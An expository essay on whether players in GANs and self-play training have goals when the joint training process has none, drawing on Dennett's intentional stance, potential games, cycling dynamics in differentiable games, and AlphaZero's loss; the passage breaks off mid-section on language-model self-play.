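# Whether self-play players have goals when the joint training process has none

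## What a player, a loss and a goal are

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into pictures. The discriminator takes a picture and estimates the probability that it came from a collection of real photographs rather than from the generator. The discriminator scores well when its probabilities are accurate, and the generator scores well when the discriminator rates its pictures as real. During training, each network changes a little at a time in the direction that improves its own score. After enough training, the generator can produce pictures of bedrooms that look like real photographs.

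It is easy to say what the discriminator or the generator is getting better at, but much harder to say what the pair is getting better at. A gain for one is usually a setback for the other, and there may be no single number that both sets of changes move in the same direction. Yet the run is clearly useful, since people start it to get pictures and often get them. Does the run as a whole have a goal, or do only its parts have goals? The same question arises wherever programs learn by playing against one another or against themselves, and the answer depends partly on mathematics and partly on what the word "goal" means.

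### Gradient descent, with one loss and with several

A neural network computes its output from its input using parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often many millions of them. Training changes these numbers using a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network is doing. (Game players and economists tend to use rewards, payoffs or profits, where higher is better, but that only reverses the sign.) The gradient of the loss has one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

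With one loss this is dependable. As Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, recall, gradient descent on a single function arrives under a broad range of conditions at a local minimum, a point from which no small change lowers the loss any further. Their own subject is what happens when there are several losses at once. They treat such a training run as a game. A player is a part of the run that has its own loss, and the training changes that player's parameters so as to lower that loss. If w₁, …, wₙ are the parameters of the n players and ℓᵢ is the loss of player i, the simplest rule is

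wᵢ ← wᵢ − η ∇ᵢ ℓᵢ(w₁, …, wₙ), for every i at once,

where η is a small step size and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to player i's own parameters only. The loss ℓᵢ depends on what everybody is doing, but player i can move only wᵢ.

Under this rule, each player's step treats the other players as fixed, as Grosse (2022) puts it in the lecture slides *Differentiable Games*. But the other players update at the same time, so a step that would have lowered a player's loss if the others had stayed fixed may raise it instead. The joint update is all the players' steps taken together as one movement of all the parameters. In special cases it is a step downhill on a single function, called a potential, but Letcher and colleagues see no reason to expect this in general. They also point out that without a single objective there is no obvious way to measure progress, and that the two losses in a GAN are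 poor guides to picture quality.

GANs are the best-known method that optimises no single objective, but the same paper lists several others, including hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one module sets tasks for another, and "intrinsic curiosity", in which a program earns reward for reaching situations that another part of the program predicts badly.

### Three ways to arrange the players

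The players in a GAN are two networks, each with its own parameters. The generator only makes pictures, and the discriminator only judges them. After training, people who wanted pictures keep the generator and usually throw the discriminator away.

Games such as chess allow a simpler arrangement, self-play, in which one network plays both sides. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a current example, a program called Ataraxos. Stratego is a two-player board wargame in which neither side can see which enemy piece is which. Earlier attempts to build a program that mastered it had cost millions of dollars without reaching the level of the best humans. Ataraxos went well beyond that level for a few thousand dollars. The work appeared in *Nature* in September 2026, according to *This game-playing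 AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026). Ataraxos combines self-play with search during the game, meaning that it also calculates ahead before it moves. In self-play, both sides share one set of parameters, so it is not obvious whether the training run has two players or one.

A third arrangement uses a population. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, divide training for games into two nested loops. The inner loop improves one network against a pool of opponents, and the outer loop determines which opponents are in the pool. In plain self-play the pool holds only the current network, so the outer loop has no selection to make. In the league behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, the pool held "main agents" alongside "exploiters", which were trained to find weaknesses in the others.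 Another family of methods grows the pool step by step. Each new member is a best response to a mixture of the existing ones, meaning a strategy that scores highest against that mixture while those opponents stay fixed. Many members of such a pool are frozen copies of earlier networks. A frozen copy takes part in games, but its parameters no longer change, so it is not a player in the sense above.

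### A working definition of a goal

People say that humans, dogs and companies have goals, and they say the same of chess programs with less confidence. A definition that required conscious plans would exclude training runs without examining them. The usual alternative comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those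 beliefs. This is often the only practical way to predict a chess computer's moves. A typical position has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, and assuming that the computer wants to win narrows the prediction to those.

Dennett concludes that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. We can use his test for the puzzle about training runs without taking a position on belief. A system has a goal to the extent that treating it as acting to bring about some outcome predicts what it does, including what it would do if circumstances changed.

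The clause about changed circumstances matters because almost any story will fit behaviour that has already happened. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict, from physics alone, every movement of a stockbroker's finger as the broker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss that the broker could have placed the order with any of indefinitely many other movements and had the same effect on the market. Talk of goals describes the pattern that stays the same across those movements. The matching check for a game-playing program is to give it positions it has never met, or to block its usual route to a win, and see whether it still finds a way to win. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) likewise connects having a goal with coping well in unfamiliar settings. But predicting what a system will do in unfamiliar settings requires assumptions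 about how it works inside, and naming its goal does not supply them, as *grokking the intentional stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out.

The definition may be too easy to satisfy, since Dennett is happy to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler because it "believes" the room is warm enough. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, explain why this case feels so marginal by comparing the lengths of two descriptions. The rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A falling stone is better described without a goal, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of its path. The network inside AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is better described with one. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers,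 whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line and predicts a great deal.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, makes a similar distinction based on unity. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical mechanism covers just those cases, so "it wants food" groups together cases that physiology would treat separately. In a thermostat, one switch covers all the cases. The thermostat therefore only barely passes the test, which is acceptable because the definition is a matter of degree.

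Utility functions pose a worse threat. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. If it gives every outcome the same number, any system maximises it perfectly, whatever the system does. A GAN run would then have a goal, and so would a brick or any other object. Dennett's version of the problem is a lectern that can be described as wanting above all to stay at the centre of the civilised world, and as achieving this by not moving.

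We can rule out trivial goals by requiring that a goal help predict behaviour. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and Dennett observes that we chose its desires to fit. A constant utility function is even less informative, because it favours no action over any other. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn this requirement into a formal measure, which counts only how much better a utility function predicts behaviour than random guessing does. They prove that the score is zero for any utility that the system's decisions cannot affect, including a constant one. So anyone who says that a whole training run has a goal needs to name an outcome that the run might have failed to reach.

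Not everyone accepts that such a test finds anything in the system itself. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, because it shows only how well a formal model fits the thing modelled. Dennett partly accepted an earlier form of this objection. He held that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it then predicts is a "perfectly objective" matter. That seems right, but the observer still chooses which outcomes to try and which rival descriptions to compare them with, and two observers who choose differently may disagree about a borderline case. We can still compare a player with the whole run if we hold both to the same standard.

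### Four things that might have the goal

When people say that "the system" wants to win, they may have any of four things in mind.

One is the player during training. In this sense, a player acts by changing its parameters. Treating it as acting to lower its loss yields real predictions, for instance that if someone swaps in a new opponent, the parameters will start to drift towards whatever beats that opponent. But the update rule also fits on one line, so the player in training is an awkward case for the comparison of descriptions, and is closer to the thermostat than AlphaGo's network is.

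The trained policy is the fixed network that remains when training stops and that people can use on its own. It makes moves or pictures, and its parameters no longer change. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* records a match in which Ataraxos played a fixed strategy and beat Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt and could look for its weaknesses from game to game, which another former world champion considered a large handicap for the machine. The trained policy may also differ from every version of the player that existed during training. For competition, Straka and colleagues use a running average of their program's parameters from the whole course of training, because the average consistently plays better than the latest version. Training applies gradient steps only to the latest version.

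The joint process is the players taken together with their interactions. Its behaviour is the path that all the parameters follow under the joint update. To say that a GAN run has the goal of producing pictures that nobody can tell from photographs, for example, is to claim that it moves towards such pictures and would still reach them from a different starting point or after a disturbance.

The last candidates are the designers, who set up the run. They are the only candidates that everyone agrees have goals, but what they want need not appear in any loss. Straka and colleagues wanted a program that could beat the best human players of Generals.io, an online strategy game. The reward in training was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss in games the network played against itself, and no human game counted towards it. Designers of GANs want good pictures, but neither network's loss measures that,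 so they use separate measures such as the "inception score". Letcher and colleagues judge that even this score is no substitute for looking at the pictures.

There are three competing views of what has goals in self-play. The first is that only the players do, and the joint training process is just the result of their interaction, much as traders who each seek a profit can form a market that maximises nothing. The second is that the joint process can have a goal that none of the players has, provided that treating it as pursuing an outcome accurately predicts where it goes. The third is that even the players need not pursue what their losses measure, because a loss shapes a network without determining what the trained network will pursue.

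## When the players' losses add up to no common objective

Whichever of the three views is right about goals, all three have to accept the same mathematics of what happens when several players follow their own gradients at once. Write π₁, …, πₙ for the players' profits (a profit is a loss with its sign reversed) and w for all their parameters together. Each player climbs its own profit, so the joint update is the list

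ξ(w) = (∇₁π₁(w), …, ∇ₙπₙ(w)),

in which the first entry is the slope of player 1's profit in player 1's own parameters, and so on. A potential is a single function φ(w) whose gradient is this whole list.

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potential games in a 1996 paper of that name. In a game with a potential, the players' separate steps amount to gradient ascent on a single function, φ, so it is easy to say what the joint process is doing. Someone who saw only the parameters change could not tell whether several players or one program was maximizing φ. Most games have no potential. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) traces the main difference between training one learner and training several to whether a potential exists.

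### How to tell whether a potential exists

The test uses the game's Jacobian, a square table of second derivatives with one row and one column for every parameter. The entry in row a and column b is the rate at which entry a of the joint update changes as parameter b increases. A joint update that is smooth over the whole parameter space has a potential exactly when this table is symmetric at every point, meaning that swapping its rows with its columns changes nothing.

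One half of this is easy to see. If the joint update is the gradient of φ, then every entry in the table is a second derivative of φ, and the order in which we take two derivatives makes no difference. For the other half, we can build φ by walking from the origin to any point w and adding up the slope along the way. Symmetry guarantees that every route gives the same total. (The guarantee can fail if the parameter space has a hole in it, because two routes might pass on opposite sides. That is why the test asks for the whole space.)

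Within one player's own parameters the table is always symmetric, because those entries are all second derivatives of that player's profit. Only the entries that link different players can spoil it. For two players with one parameter each, the condition is

∂²π₁/∂w₁∂w₂ = ∂²π₂/∂w₁∂w₂.

In words, a small increase in w₂ must change the slope that player 1 climbs by just as much as a small increase in w₁ changes the slope that player 2 climbs. Nothing makes two separately chosen profits agree in this way. The condition fails when the two effects are opposite. It also fails when influence runs in one direction only, so that player 2's parameter alters player 1's slope but player 1's parameter leaves player 2's slope alone. (All this assumes that each player has parameters of its own, unlike self-play in which one network plays both sides.)

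A training script with only one line labelled "loss" may still be running a game that has no potential. Machine-learning software has an instruction, usually called stop_gradient, that makes the program treat some quantity as a constant when it computes slopes. With it, a programmer can write what looks like a single loss and still get the joint update of such a game. Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) argue in *Smooth Markets* that any smooth joint update can come from a single expression of this kind.

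### Two players going round in a circle

The standard example has two players with one parameter each. Player 1's profit is w₁w₂ and player 2's is −w₁w₂. Garrido-Merchán describes it as a continuous form of matching pennies, the game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and as the core of a GAN's objective. The slope of player 1's profit is w₂ and the slope of player 2's is −w₁, so the joint update is

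ξ = (w₂, −w₁).

Raising w₂ by one unit adds 1 to player 1's slope, while raising w₁ by one unit subtracts 1 from player 2's. These two effects would have to be equal for the game to have a potential, so it has none.

Suppose that the players start at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. Since w₂ is positive, player 1 gains by raising w₁. Once w₁ is positive, player 2 gains by lowering w₂. Eventually w₂ falls below zero, and from then on player 1 gains by lowering w₁ again. If the steps are infinitely small, the players travel in a circle around the point (0, 0). We can check this by computing how fast the squared distance from the centre, w₁² + w₂², changes:

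2w₁ · w₂ + 2w₂ · (−w₁) = 0.

Letcher and colleagues treat the distance as a conserved quantity, like energy in a frictionless system. They prove a similar conservation law for every game whose Jacobian is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns flips the sign of every entry.

The circle gives a second proof that there is no potential. On a circle of radius 1, the position at time t is w₁ = sin t, w₂ = cos t, and one lap takes 2π units of time. Player 1's own movement adds to player 1's profit at the rate w₂ · w₂ = cos² t, and player 2's own movement adds to player 2's profit at the rate sin² t. These rates always sum to 1, so the players' gains from their own moves total 2π over a lap. If a potential φ existed, it would rise by that total over the lap. But the players end where they began, so φ would have to return to its starting value, which is a contradiction.

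Neither player's profit is higher at the end of a lap, despite its share of the 2π. Player 1's actual profit is sin t cos t, which swings between −½ and ½ twice in each lap and returns to its starting value. Over the lap, player 1's own moves raise its profit by π, and player 2's moves lower it by π. The same is true for player 2, with the roles reversed.

Real training takes steps of some definite size, and then the path is no longer a circle. With step size η the players move from (w₁, w₂) to (w₁ + ηw₂, w₂ − ηw₁). When we square and add the new coordinates, the cross terms cancel and leave

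(1 + η²)(w₁² + w₂²).

A step size of 0.1 therefore multiplies the squared distance from the centre by 1.01 at each step. Garrido-Merchán calculates that players starting at (1, 1), a distance of 1.414, are at a distance of 3.825 after 200 steps. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but do not stop it. Two thousand steps of size 0.01 cover the same training time and raise the squared distance by about 22 per cent, while the 200 larger steps multiply it by more than seven.

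### Why reweighting does not help

Counting one player more heavily than the other does not give the players in the circular game a common objective. Under Monderer and Shapley's definition, we can multiply each player's profit by a positive weight before looking for a potential. With weights α₁ and α₂, the symmetry condition in this game becomes α₁ = −α₂, which no two positive numbers satisfy. In training, different weights amount to different learning rates for the two players. The players' circular path becomes an ellipse, but they still return to where they started.

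A closed path rules out a potential and, more generally, any function of the parameters that always increases as they move. After one lap, such a function would have to be higher than at the start, but the parameters would be the same, so its value would be too. If a common objective is something that always increases, then no function, however complicated, can be one here.

This argument no longer applies with finite steps, because the spiral never returns to an earlier point. The distance from the centre rises at every step, but this growth comes from the size of the steps and vanishes as they shrink. It would be odd to call increasing this distance an aim of the training run, since the distance has no bearing on either player's score.

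The difference between a potential and a function that merely always rises also matters in practice. Popular training methods such as Adam adjust the learning rate separately for each parameter, so their steps usually don't follow the exact gradient of any function. This does little harm in a potential game because, as Balduzzi and Czarnecki's group point out, a step that rescales the slopes of φ by positive amounts still points uphill on φ. Games without a potential lack this protection. The group simulates a game in which player 1's profit is w₁w₂ − (ε/2)w₁² and player 2's is −(ε/2)w₂², where ε is a small positive number. w₂ heads for zero regardless of w₁, and w₁ should follow. With equal learning rates and a little noise, both do. When the simulation cuts player 2's learning rate to an eighth, the pair becomes less stable, and w₁ keeps getting knocked away from zero.

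### Gains that do not add up

The circular game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's equal loss, but a zero-sum game can still have a potential. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the player who controls x has loss x² + y² and the player who controls y has loss −(x² + y²). The function x² − y² is a potential for this game. Neither player's best direction depends on what the other does, so no cross-effect breaks the symmetry.

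A zero-sum game cannot have a potential if the players' directions of improvement depend on their opponents. *Smooth Markets* studies games in which every interaction is an exchange between two players. A player's profit is a term that depends only on its own parameters, plus the sum of its exchanges with the others, and what one side of an exchange receives, the other pays. If g(w₁, w₂) is the payment to player 1, player 2 receives −g(w₁, w₂). Each player's effect on the other's slope is therefore the same second derivative, but with opposite signs. A potential requires the two effects to be equal, so both would have to be zero, and neither player's direction would depend on the other. In a strictly zero-sum GAN, the discriminator's direction of improvement depends on the generator's pictures, so the game has no potential, and positive weights cannot give it one.

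Balduzzi and colleagues, who call the players firms, show that such players do not maximise their total profit. When all the profits are added up, the exchanges between firms cancel, leaving only the terms that depend on each firm's own parameters. To maximise the total, firms would therefore have to ignore their dealings with one another. They do not maximise total revenue either, since that would require them to ignore costs.

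Every player can move to increase its own profit while the total stays the same, because each step treats the other players as fixed. In the circular game, the joint update moves player 1 by w₂ and player 2 by −w₁. If player 1 moved alone, its profit would go from w₁w₂ to (w₁ + w₂)w₂, a gain of w₂². If player 2 moved alone, it would gain w₁². These expected gains add up to w₁² + w₂², which is positive everywhere except at the centre, but the players' actual gains add up to zero because their profits always sum to zero.

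At the point (1, 1), each player's expected gain is 1. Their moves take them to (2, 0), where both profits are zero. Player 1's profit has fallen from 1 to 0, so it has lost 1 instead of gaining 1. Player 2's profit has risen from −1 to 0, so it has gained the full 1. The 2π that the players gain by their own moves in each lap of the unit circle accumulates from the same error, which is to leave out the effect of the other player's move.

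### How freely the joint process can behave

Joint updates can follow paths much more complicated than a circle. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every continuous dynamical system, meaning any rule that gives each point in parameter space a continuously varying direction and speed, is the joint update of some game. Their one-line proof assigns each coordinate to a separate player and defines that player's profit as the running total of the desired speed along that coordinate. The slope of a running total is the quantity being totalled, so each player's gradient equals the desired speed along its own coordinate.

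For example, the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection, become a three-player game when each variable is assigned to a player. Each player's profit has a single, well-defined peak in its own parameter when the other two stay fixed, yet the joint motion is chaotic, so sensitive to its starting point that nobody can predict it far ahead. The same construction also covers systems that move straight to one point from any start. We therefore can't tell how the players will move jointly, or whether they will settle at one point, just from knowing that each climbs its own profit.

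Changing the game or the training rule can stop the circling in the original example. Adding a small multiple of the square of each player's own parameter to that player's loss makes the path spiral in to the centre, though the game still has no potential. The extragradient rule also draws the players inward. Under this rule, each player computes a trial step, then updates from its original position using the slopes at the trial point. Garrido-Merchán finds that this brings the players from a distance of 1.414 to 0.523 in 200 steps, whereas the ordinary rule had sent them out to 3.825. This raises the hope that some better rule would always settle.

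Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, proves that none does, under assumptions that are generous to the rule. The result concerns losses, so lower is better. A critical point is one where every player's own gradient is zero. Letcher calls a training rule "reasonable" if it meets two conditions:

- It comes to rest only at critical points, since otherwise some player could still improve by following its gradient.
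- With suitable settings, it almost never converges to a strict maximum, which is a critical point where each player's loss is at a peak in its own parameters, so that moving away improves matters for everyone.

Letcher's game, in which every such rule fails, has two players and an exchange between them of the kind described above. Both losses are analytic, a strong form of smoothness, and both go to infinity as the parameters do, so diverging is the worst outcome for both players. The game is also nondegenerate, meaning that its Jacobian is invertible at every critical point. With a single loss, conditions like these are enough for gradient descent with a small enough step to converge to a critical point. But the only critical point in Letcher's game is a strict maximum. A reasonable rule would not converge to a strict maximum or stop somewhere that is not a critical point, so it must either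 send both losses to infinity or keep moving within a bounded region forever.

A single loss could not produce this situation. If it rises to infinity in every direction, it must have a lowest point somewhere. Two losses each have their own low points, and nothing requires those to coincide. A simpler, zero-sum game from the same paper shows how the players get stuck. Player 1 controls x and has the loss

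xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4,

and player 2 controls y and has the same expression with its sign reversed. Near the centre the squared terms push both players outward. Far from the centre the fourth powers push them back in. Meanwhile the xy term keeps turning them, as it does in the circular game. Letcher proves that a long list of existing training methods, extragradient among them, almost surely circulate in this game without settling if their steps are small enough. In the game that defeats every reasonable rule, all of 1,000 experimental runs at a step size of 0.01 ended in cycling as well.

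Letcher defines a measure of progress as a continuous function, bounded below, that falls at every step until the rule comes to rest. A corollary rules out such a measure in both games for any reasonable rule whose parameters stay bounded. Unlike in the circular game, this result holds even with finite steps.

Still, Letcher built these games to refute a universal guarantee, which takes only one counterexample. The paper leaves open whether GANs or other large training runs behave the same way, and mentions the hope that they contain good resting points with wide regions of attraction. A good resting point is not enough without a wide region. Letcher also constructs games whose only critical point is a strict minimum, where no player can lower its loss by a small change of its own, but whose region of attraction is so small that a randomly started run will miss it with probability arbitrarily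 close to 1.

Classical game theory has a parallel dispute about Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) uses the topology of dynamical systems to prove a universal negative result about learning rules, for both exact and approximate equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, show that such theorems can depend heavily on their assumptions. An impossibility proof from 2023 relied on a degenerate game, one with numerical coincidences that almost no game has, and on a demanding definition of convergence. Without those assumptions, some rules always converge. The simplest picks an equilibrium and moves straight towards it, but computing even one step requires finding the equilibrium first. Biggar and colleagues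 conjecture that no rule with steps that are easy to compute can converge in every game, unless Nash equilibria are themselves easy to compute. If they are right, the obstacle is that players cannot easily compute which way to move, even though a suitable direction exists.

### A common objective that leads nowhere

It would be natural to conclude that the lack of a potential is what makes games misbehave. *Smooth Markets* has a simple example against this. Change one sign in the circular game, so that both players profit from w₁w₂, and charge each a small cost for the size of its own parameter:

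π₁ = w₁w₂ − (ε/2)w₁², π₂ = w₁w₂ − (ε/2)w₂².

Now raising either player's parameter by 1 raises the other's slope by 1, so the Jacobian is symmetric. The potential is φ = w₁w₂ − (ε/2)(w₁² + w₂²). Each player's problem is easy when the other's parameter is fixed. If ε is 0.1 and player 2's parameter stays at 1, player 1 does best at 10 and would stop there.

But player 2 does not stay at 1. From (1, 1), each player's increase steepens the other's slope, so both parameters grow ever faster without limit. With ε = 0.1, each parameter passes 30 million after 200 steps of size 0.1, whereas the same steps took the circular game to a distance of 3.825. The game has a Nash equilibrium at (0, 0), where neither player can gain by moving alone. But both would gain by moving away from it together, and the slightest push in that direction starts the same runaway growth. Balduzzi and colleagues leave open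 whether the problem is gradients, the idea of a Nash equilibrium or the design of the game.

The players in this game share an objective, φ, which rises at every step from (1, 1). We can use φ to predict where the parameters will go next, which is part of what the working definition requires of a goal. But φ has no maximum, so no final state counts as achieving it.

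## Self-play in which one network plays both sides

In the previous section's games, each player had its own parameters. Self-play updates only one set, but this does not guarantee a single objective that training steadily improves. The most obvious candidate is constant, and following the usual substitute can make the network cycle.

### The total score is always zero

Let S(v, w) be the average payoff to a network with parameters v when it plays a network with parameters w. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) study games in which S(v, w) = −S(w, v). A single game of chess doesn't quite fit because White moves first, but a two-game match in which the networks swap colours does.

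When a network plays itself, v equals w and the equation becomes S(w, w) = −S(w, w), so the payoff is zero however well the network plays. The gradient of the total is therefore zero everywhere, and gradient ascent on it would leave the network unchanged. For this reason, *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models on games, defines its objective for one side at a time.

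Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, prove that a carelessly written training script can have the same problem. Their model reads a table of payoffs and writes one answer containing a strategy for each of the two players. Suppose the script scores this answer twice, as r for one player and −r for the other, and compares both scores with their common average. The average is zero, so training on one score raises the probability of the answer exactly as much as training on the other lowers it, and the two effects cancel in every batch, not just on average. The proof does not cover training in which the two sides are separate copies of the model or have separate averages.

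Nie and colleagues avoid the problem by not training the players against each other. They score each answer by its exploitability, the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses, which is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. This gives the model a single ordinary objective. They trained it only on payoff tables with two or three moves per player, then tested it on tables with five. The share of test games in which at least one of four attempts came close to equilibrium rose from 2 per cent to an average of 37 per cent, though the three training runs ranged from 14 to 58 per cent. Computing exploitability requires finding a best response for each player, which is easy in a small table but impractical in chess.

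### Training against a frozen copy

Most self-play keeps the players competing and treats the opponent as fixed during each update. At each step, the program copies the current parameters w, computes the gradient of S(v, w) with respect to v alone at v = w, and moves the network along that gradient. It then replaces the copy with the updated network and repeats. Li and colleagues describe the opponent as a copy "through which no gradient is taken". The stop_gradient instruction blocks that gradient.

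In practice, one game supplies training data for both seats. Let R(v, w) be the first mover's payoff when v moves first. The first mover's choices contribute the gradient of R in its first argument, and the second mover's choices contribute the gradient of −R in its second. With both arguments at w, the sum of these contributions is the gradient, with respect to v, of

R(v, w) − R(w, v).

This is the payoff to a network v that plays a frozen copy twice, once from each seat. Adding the gradients from the two seats is therefore the same as training one network for a two-game match against a frozen copy of its current version.

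### Rankings and rock-paper-scissors

Balduzzi and Garnelo's group show that every game of this symmetric kind splits into two parts. In the transitive part, each network v has a rating f(v), and its payoff against w is the difference f(v) − f(w). In the cyclic part, every network's payoffs average out to zero over all possible opponents, so each win comes with losses elsewhere. We can find the rating by averaging a network's payoff over all opponents, and whatever is left is cyclic. (The rating depends on how heavily we count each opponent in the average.)

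A simple payoff with both parts is

S(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + vᵀAw,

where A is a square table of numbers and vᵀAw means that we multiply each parameter of v by each parameter of w, weight the products by the entries of A and add them up. A must be antisymmetric for one side's gain to equal the other's loss. With the opponent w fixed, the gradient with respect to v is ∇f(v) + Aw. Setting v = w gives the self-play update:

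∇f(w) + Aw.

By the symmetry test from the previous section, this update has a potential only if its Jacobian is symmetric. The Jacobian is the table of second derivatives of f, which is symmetric, plus A, which is antisymmetric, so it is symmetric only when A is zero. Even with one set of parameters, then, self-play with this payoff has a common objective exactly when the payoff has no cyclic part, and that objective is the rating f.

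The smallest case in which the joint training process has no goal has two parameters and the payoff v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. There is no rating term, and the matrix A rotates every vector by a right angle. Balduzzi and colleagues call this the disc game because they restrict the parameters to a disc. The self-play update at w is (w₂, −w₁), the same as in the two-player circular game, although both parameters now belong to one network.

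A step of size η takes the network from w to w + ηAw. Its payoff against its old self is η(w₁² + w₂²), which is positive everywhere except at the centre, so every step produces a network that beats its predecessor. Yet if the steps are very small, the network travels in a circle and returns to where it began. On a circle of radius 1, a network that is an angle δ ahead of another wins by sin δ. After a quarter of a lap, the network beats its original self by 1, the largest possible margin on that circle. After half a lap they tie, and after three quarters it loses by 1. Any three networks spaced evenly round the circle beat one another in a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors.

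Self-play can make progress without a potential. Suppose the network in the disc game had a third parameter, w₃, and a rating equal to w₃ were added to the game. The first two parameters would still go round in a circle, so there would still be no potential, but w₃ would rise at every step. The network would keep cycling through styles while getting steadily stronger.

A potential does not guarantee progress either, if it can take different values for parameters that produce the same play. Suppose a network in the disc game has one parameter, its angle on the circle, which can grow without limit. Every update increases the angle, so the angle is a potential. But after each full turn the network plays exactly as it did before. We want a higher value of a common objective to mean better play, and only a rating provides that.

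When a single rating can measure players' skill, self-play has an advantage over practising against one fixed opponent. Under the Elo system used in chess, the probability of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference in ratings. The curve is almost flat when one side is much stronger, so a network that has become much better than its fixed opponent learns almost nothing from further games. In self-play, the opponent is equally strong, which keeps the network on the steep part of the curve, where the update points in the direction that raises the rating fastest.

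Balduzzi and colleagues note that few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, and that cycles often arise when players move simultaneously or hide information. In Colonel Blotto, for example, each side secretly divides a limited army among several battlefields, and any division loses to some other. The researchers found that self-play did much worse in this game than methods that gradually grow a population of networks. With those methods, they measure progress by how well one population does against another when each uses its best mixture of networks, since a single best network may not exist. Adding networks to a population never lowers its score.

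But self-play can still work in games with hidden information. Stratego has a great deal of it, and Sokota and colleagues used self-play and search to build a program that plays far above human level. The important question for a particular game is how large its cyclic part is among networks that already play well.

### What AlphaZero's loss measures

So far the network has climbed its own payoff directly. The best-known self-play programs do not do this. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. Its network looks at a position and produces a forecast of the result and a probability for each possible move. For each position, the loss is

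(z − ẑ)² − Σₐ qₐ log pₐ + c‖w‖².

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and ẑ is the network's forecast of it. The first term trains the network to predict the result. The second term trains it to imitate a search. It compares the network's probability pₐ for each move a with the probability qₐ from the search, and is lowest when the two agree. The last term keeps the parameters small.

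This loss does not favour winning over losing. A network that correctly forecasts its own defeat has a smaller error than one that wrongly forecasts a draw. The search does favour winning. Before each move, it plays out many imagined continuations, concentrating on moves with high forecasts for the side whose turn it is, high network probabilities and few previous visits. The moves it explores most get the highest probabilities qₐ. The network then learns to suggest such moves immediately, which gives the next search a better starting point. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), this improvement requires the forecasts used in the search to be accurate enough.

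For a fixed set of games, AlphaZero's loss is an ordinary function, and gradient descent reduces it. But the network and the search together generate the games. After each update they produce new games, which change the results z and search probabilities qₐ that the network is trained to match. The gradient does not account for this change because it treats z and qₐ as constants, so the run as a whole does not descend any fixed version of the loss.

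AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had the same two training objectives, prediction and imitation, but the network being trained was separate from the one that played. The best network so far generated all the training games by playing itself. After each round of training, the new network played a match against the best one and replaced it only if it won by a margin of 55 per cent. AlphaZero drops this test and always plays with its latest parameters. Even with the test, cycles can still occur. In the disc game, a network that moved a quarter of a lap in each round would win every match and return to its starting point after four promotions.

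The claim that AlphaZero wants to win predicts a great deal about how the network and search together choose moves, though it is false as a claim about the network's loss. In 100 games against Stockfish, then the computer chess champion, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. It still beat Stockfish when Silver and colleagues started games from each of the most popular human openings, so its success did not depend on steering the game into positions it chose.

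Even this goal depends on which side the program is playing. When AlphaZero plays itself, the search looks for a win for White on one move and a win for Black on the next, so the program favours no single result throughout the game. When it plays Stockfish, it controls only one side and favours a win for that side throughout.

### Two rewards in one language model

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models by self-play, usually hoping to improve abilities that the game does not score. The prompt specifies which role the model plays, and the two roles have different rewards. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses three small games: noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both 0. Training makes each response more or less likely according to the reward for the role that produced it, and adds the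 contributions from both roles to update the shared weights.

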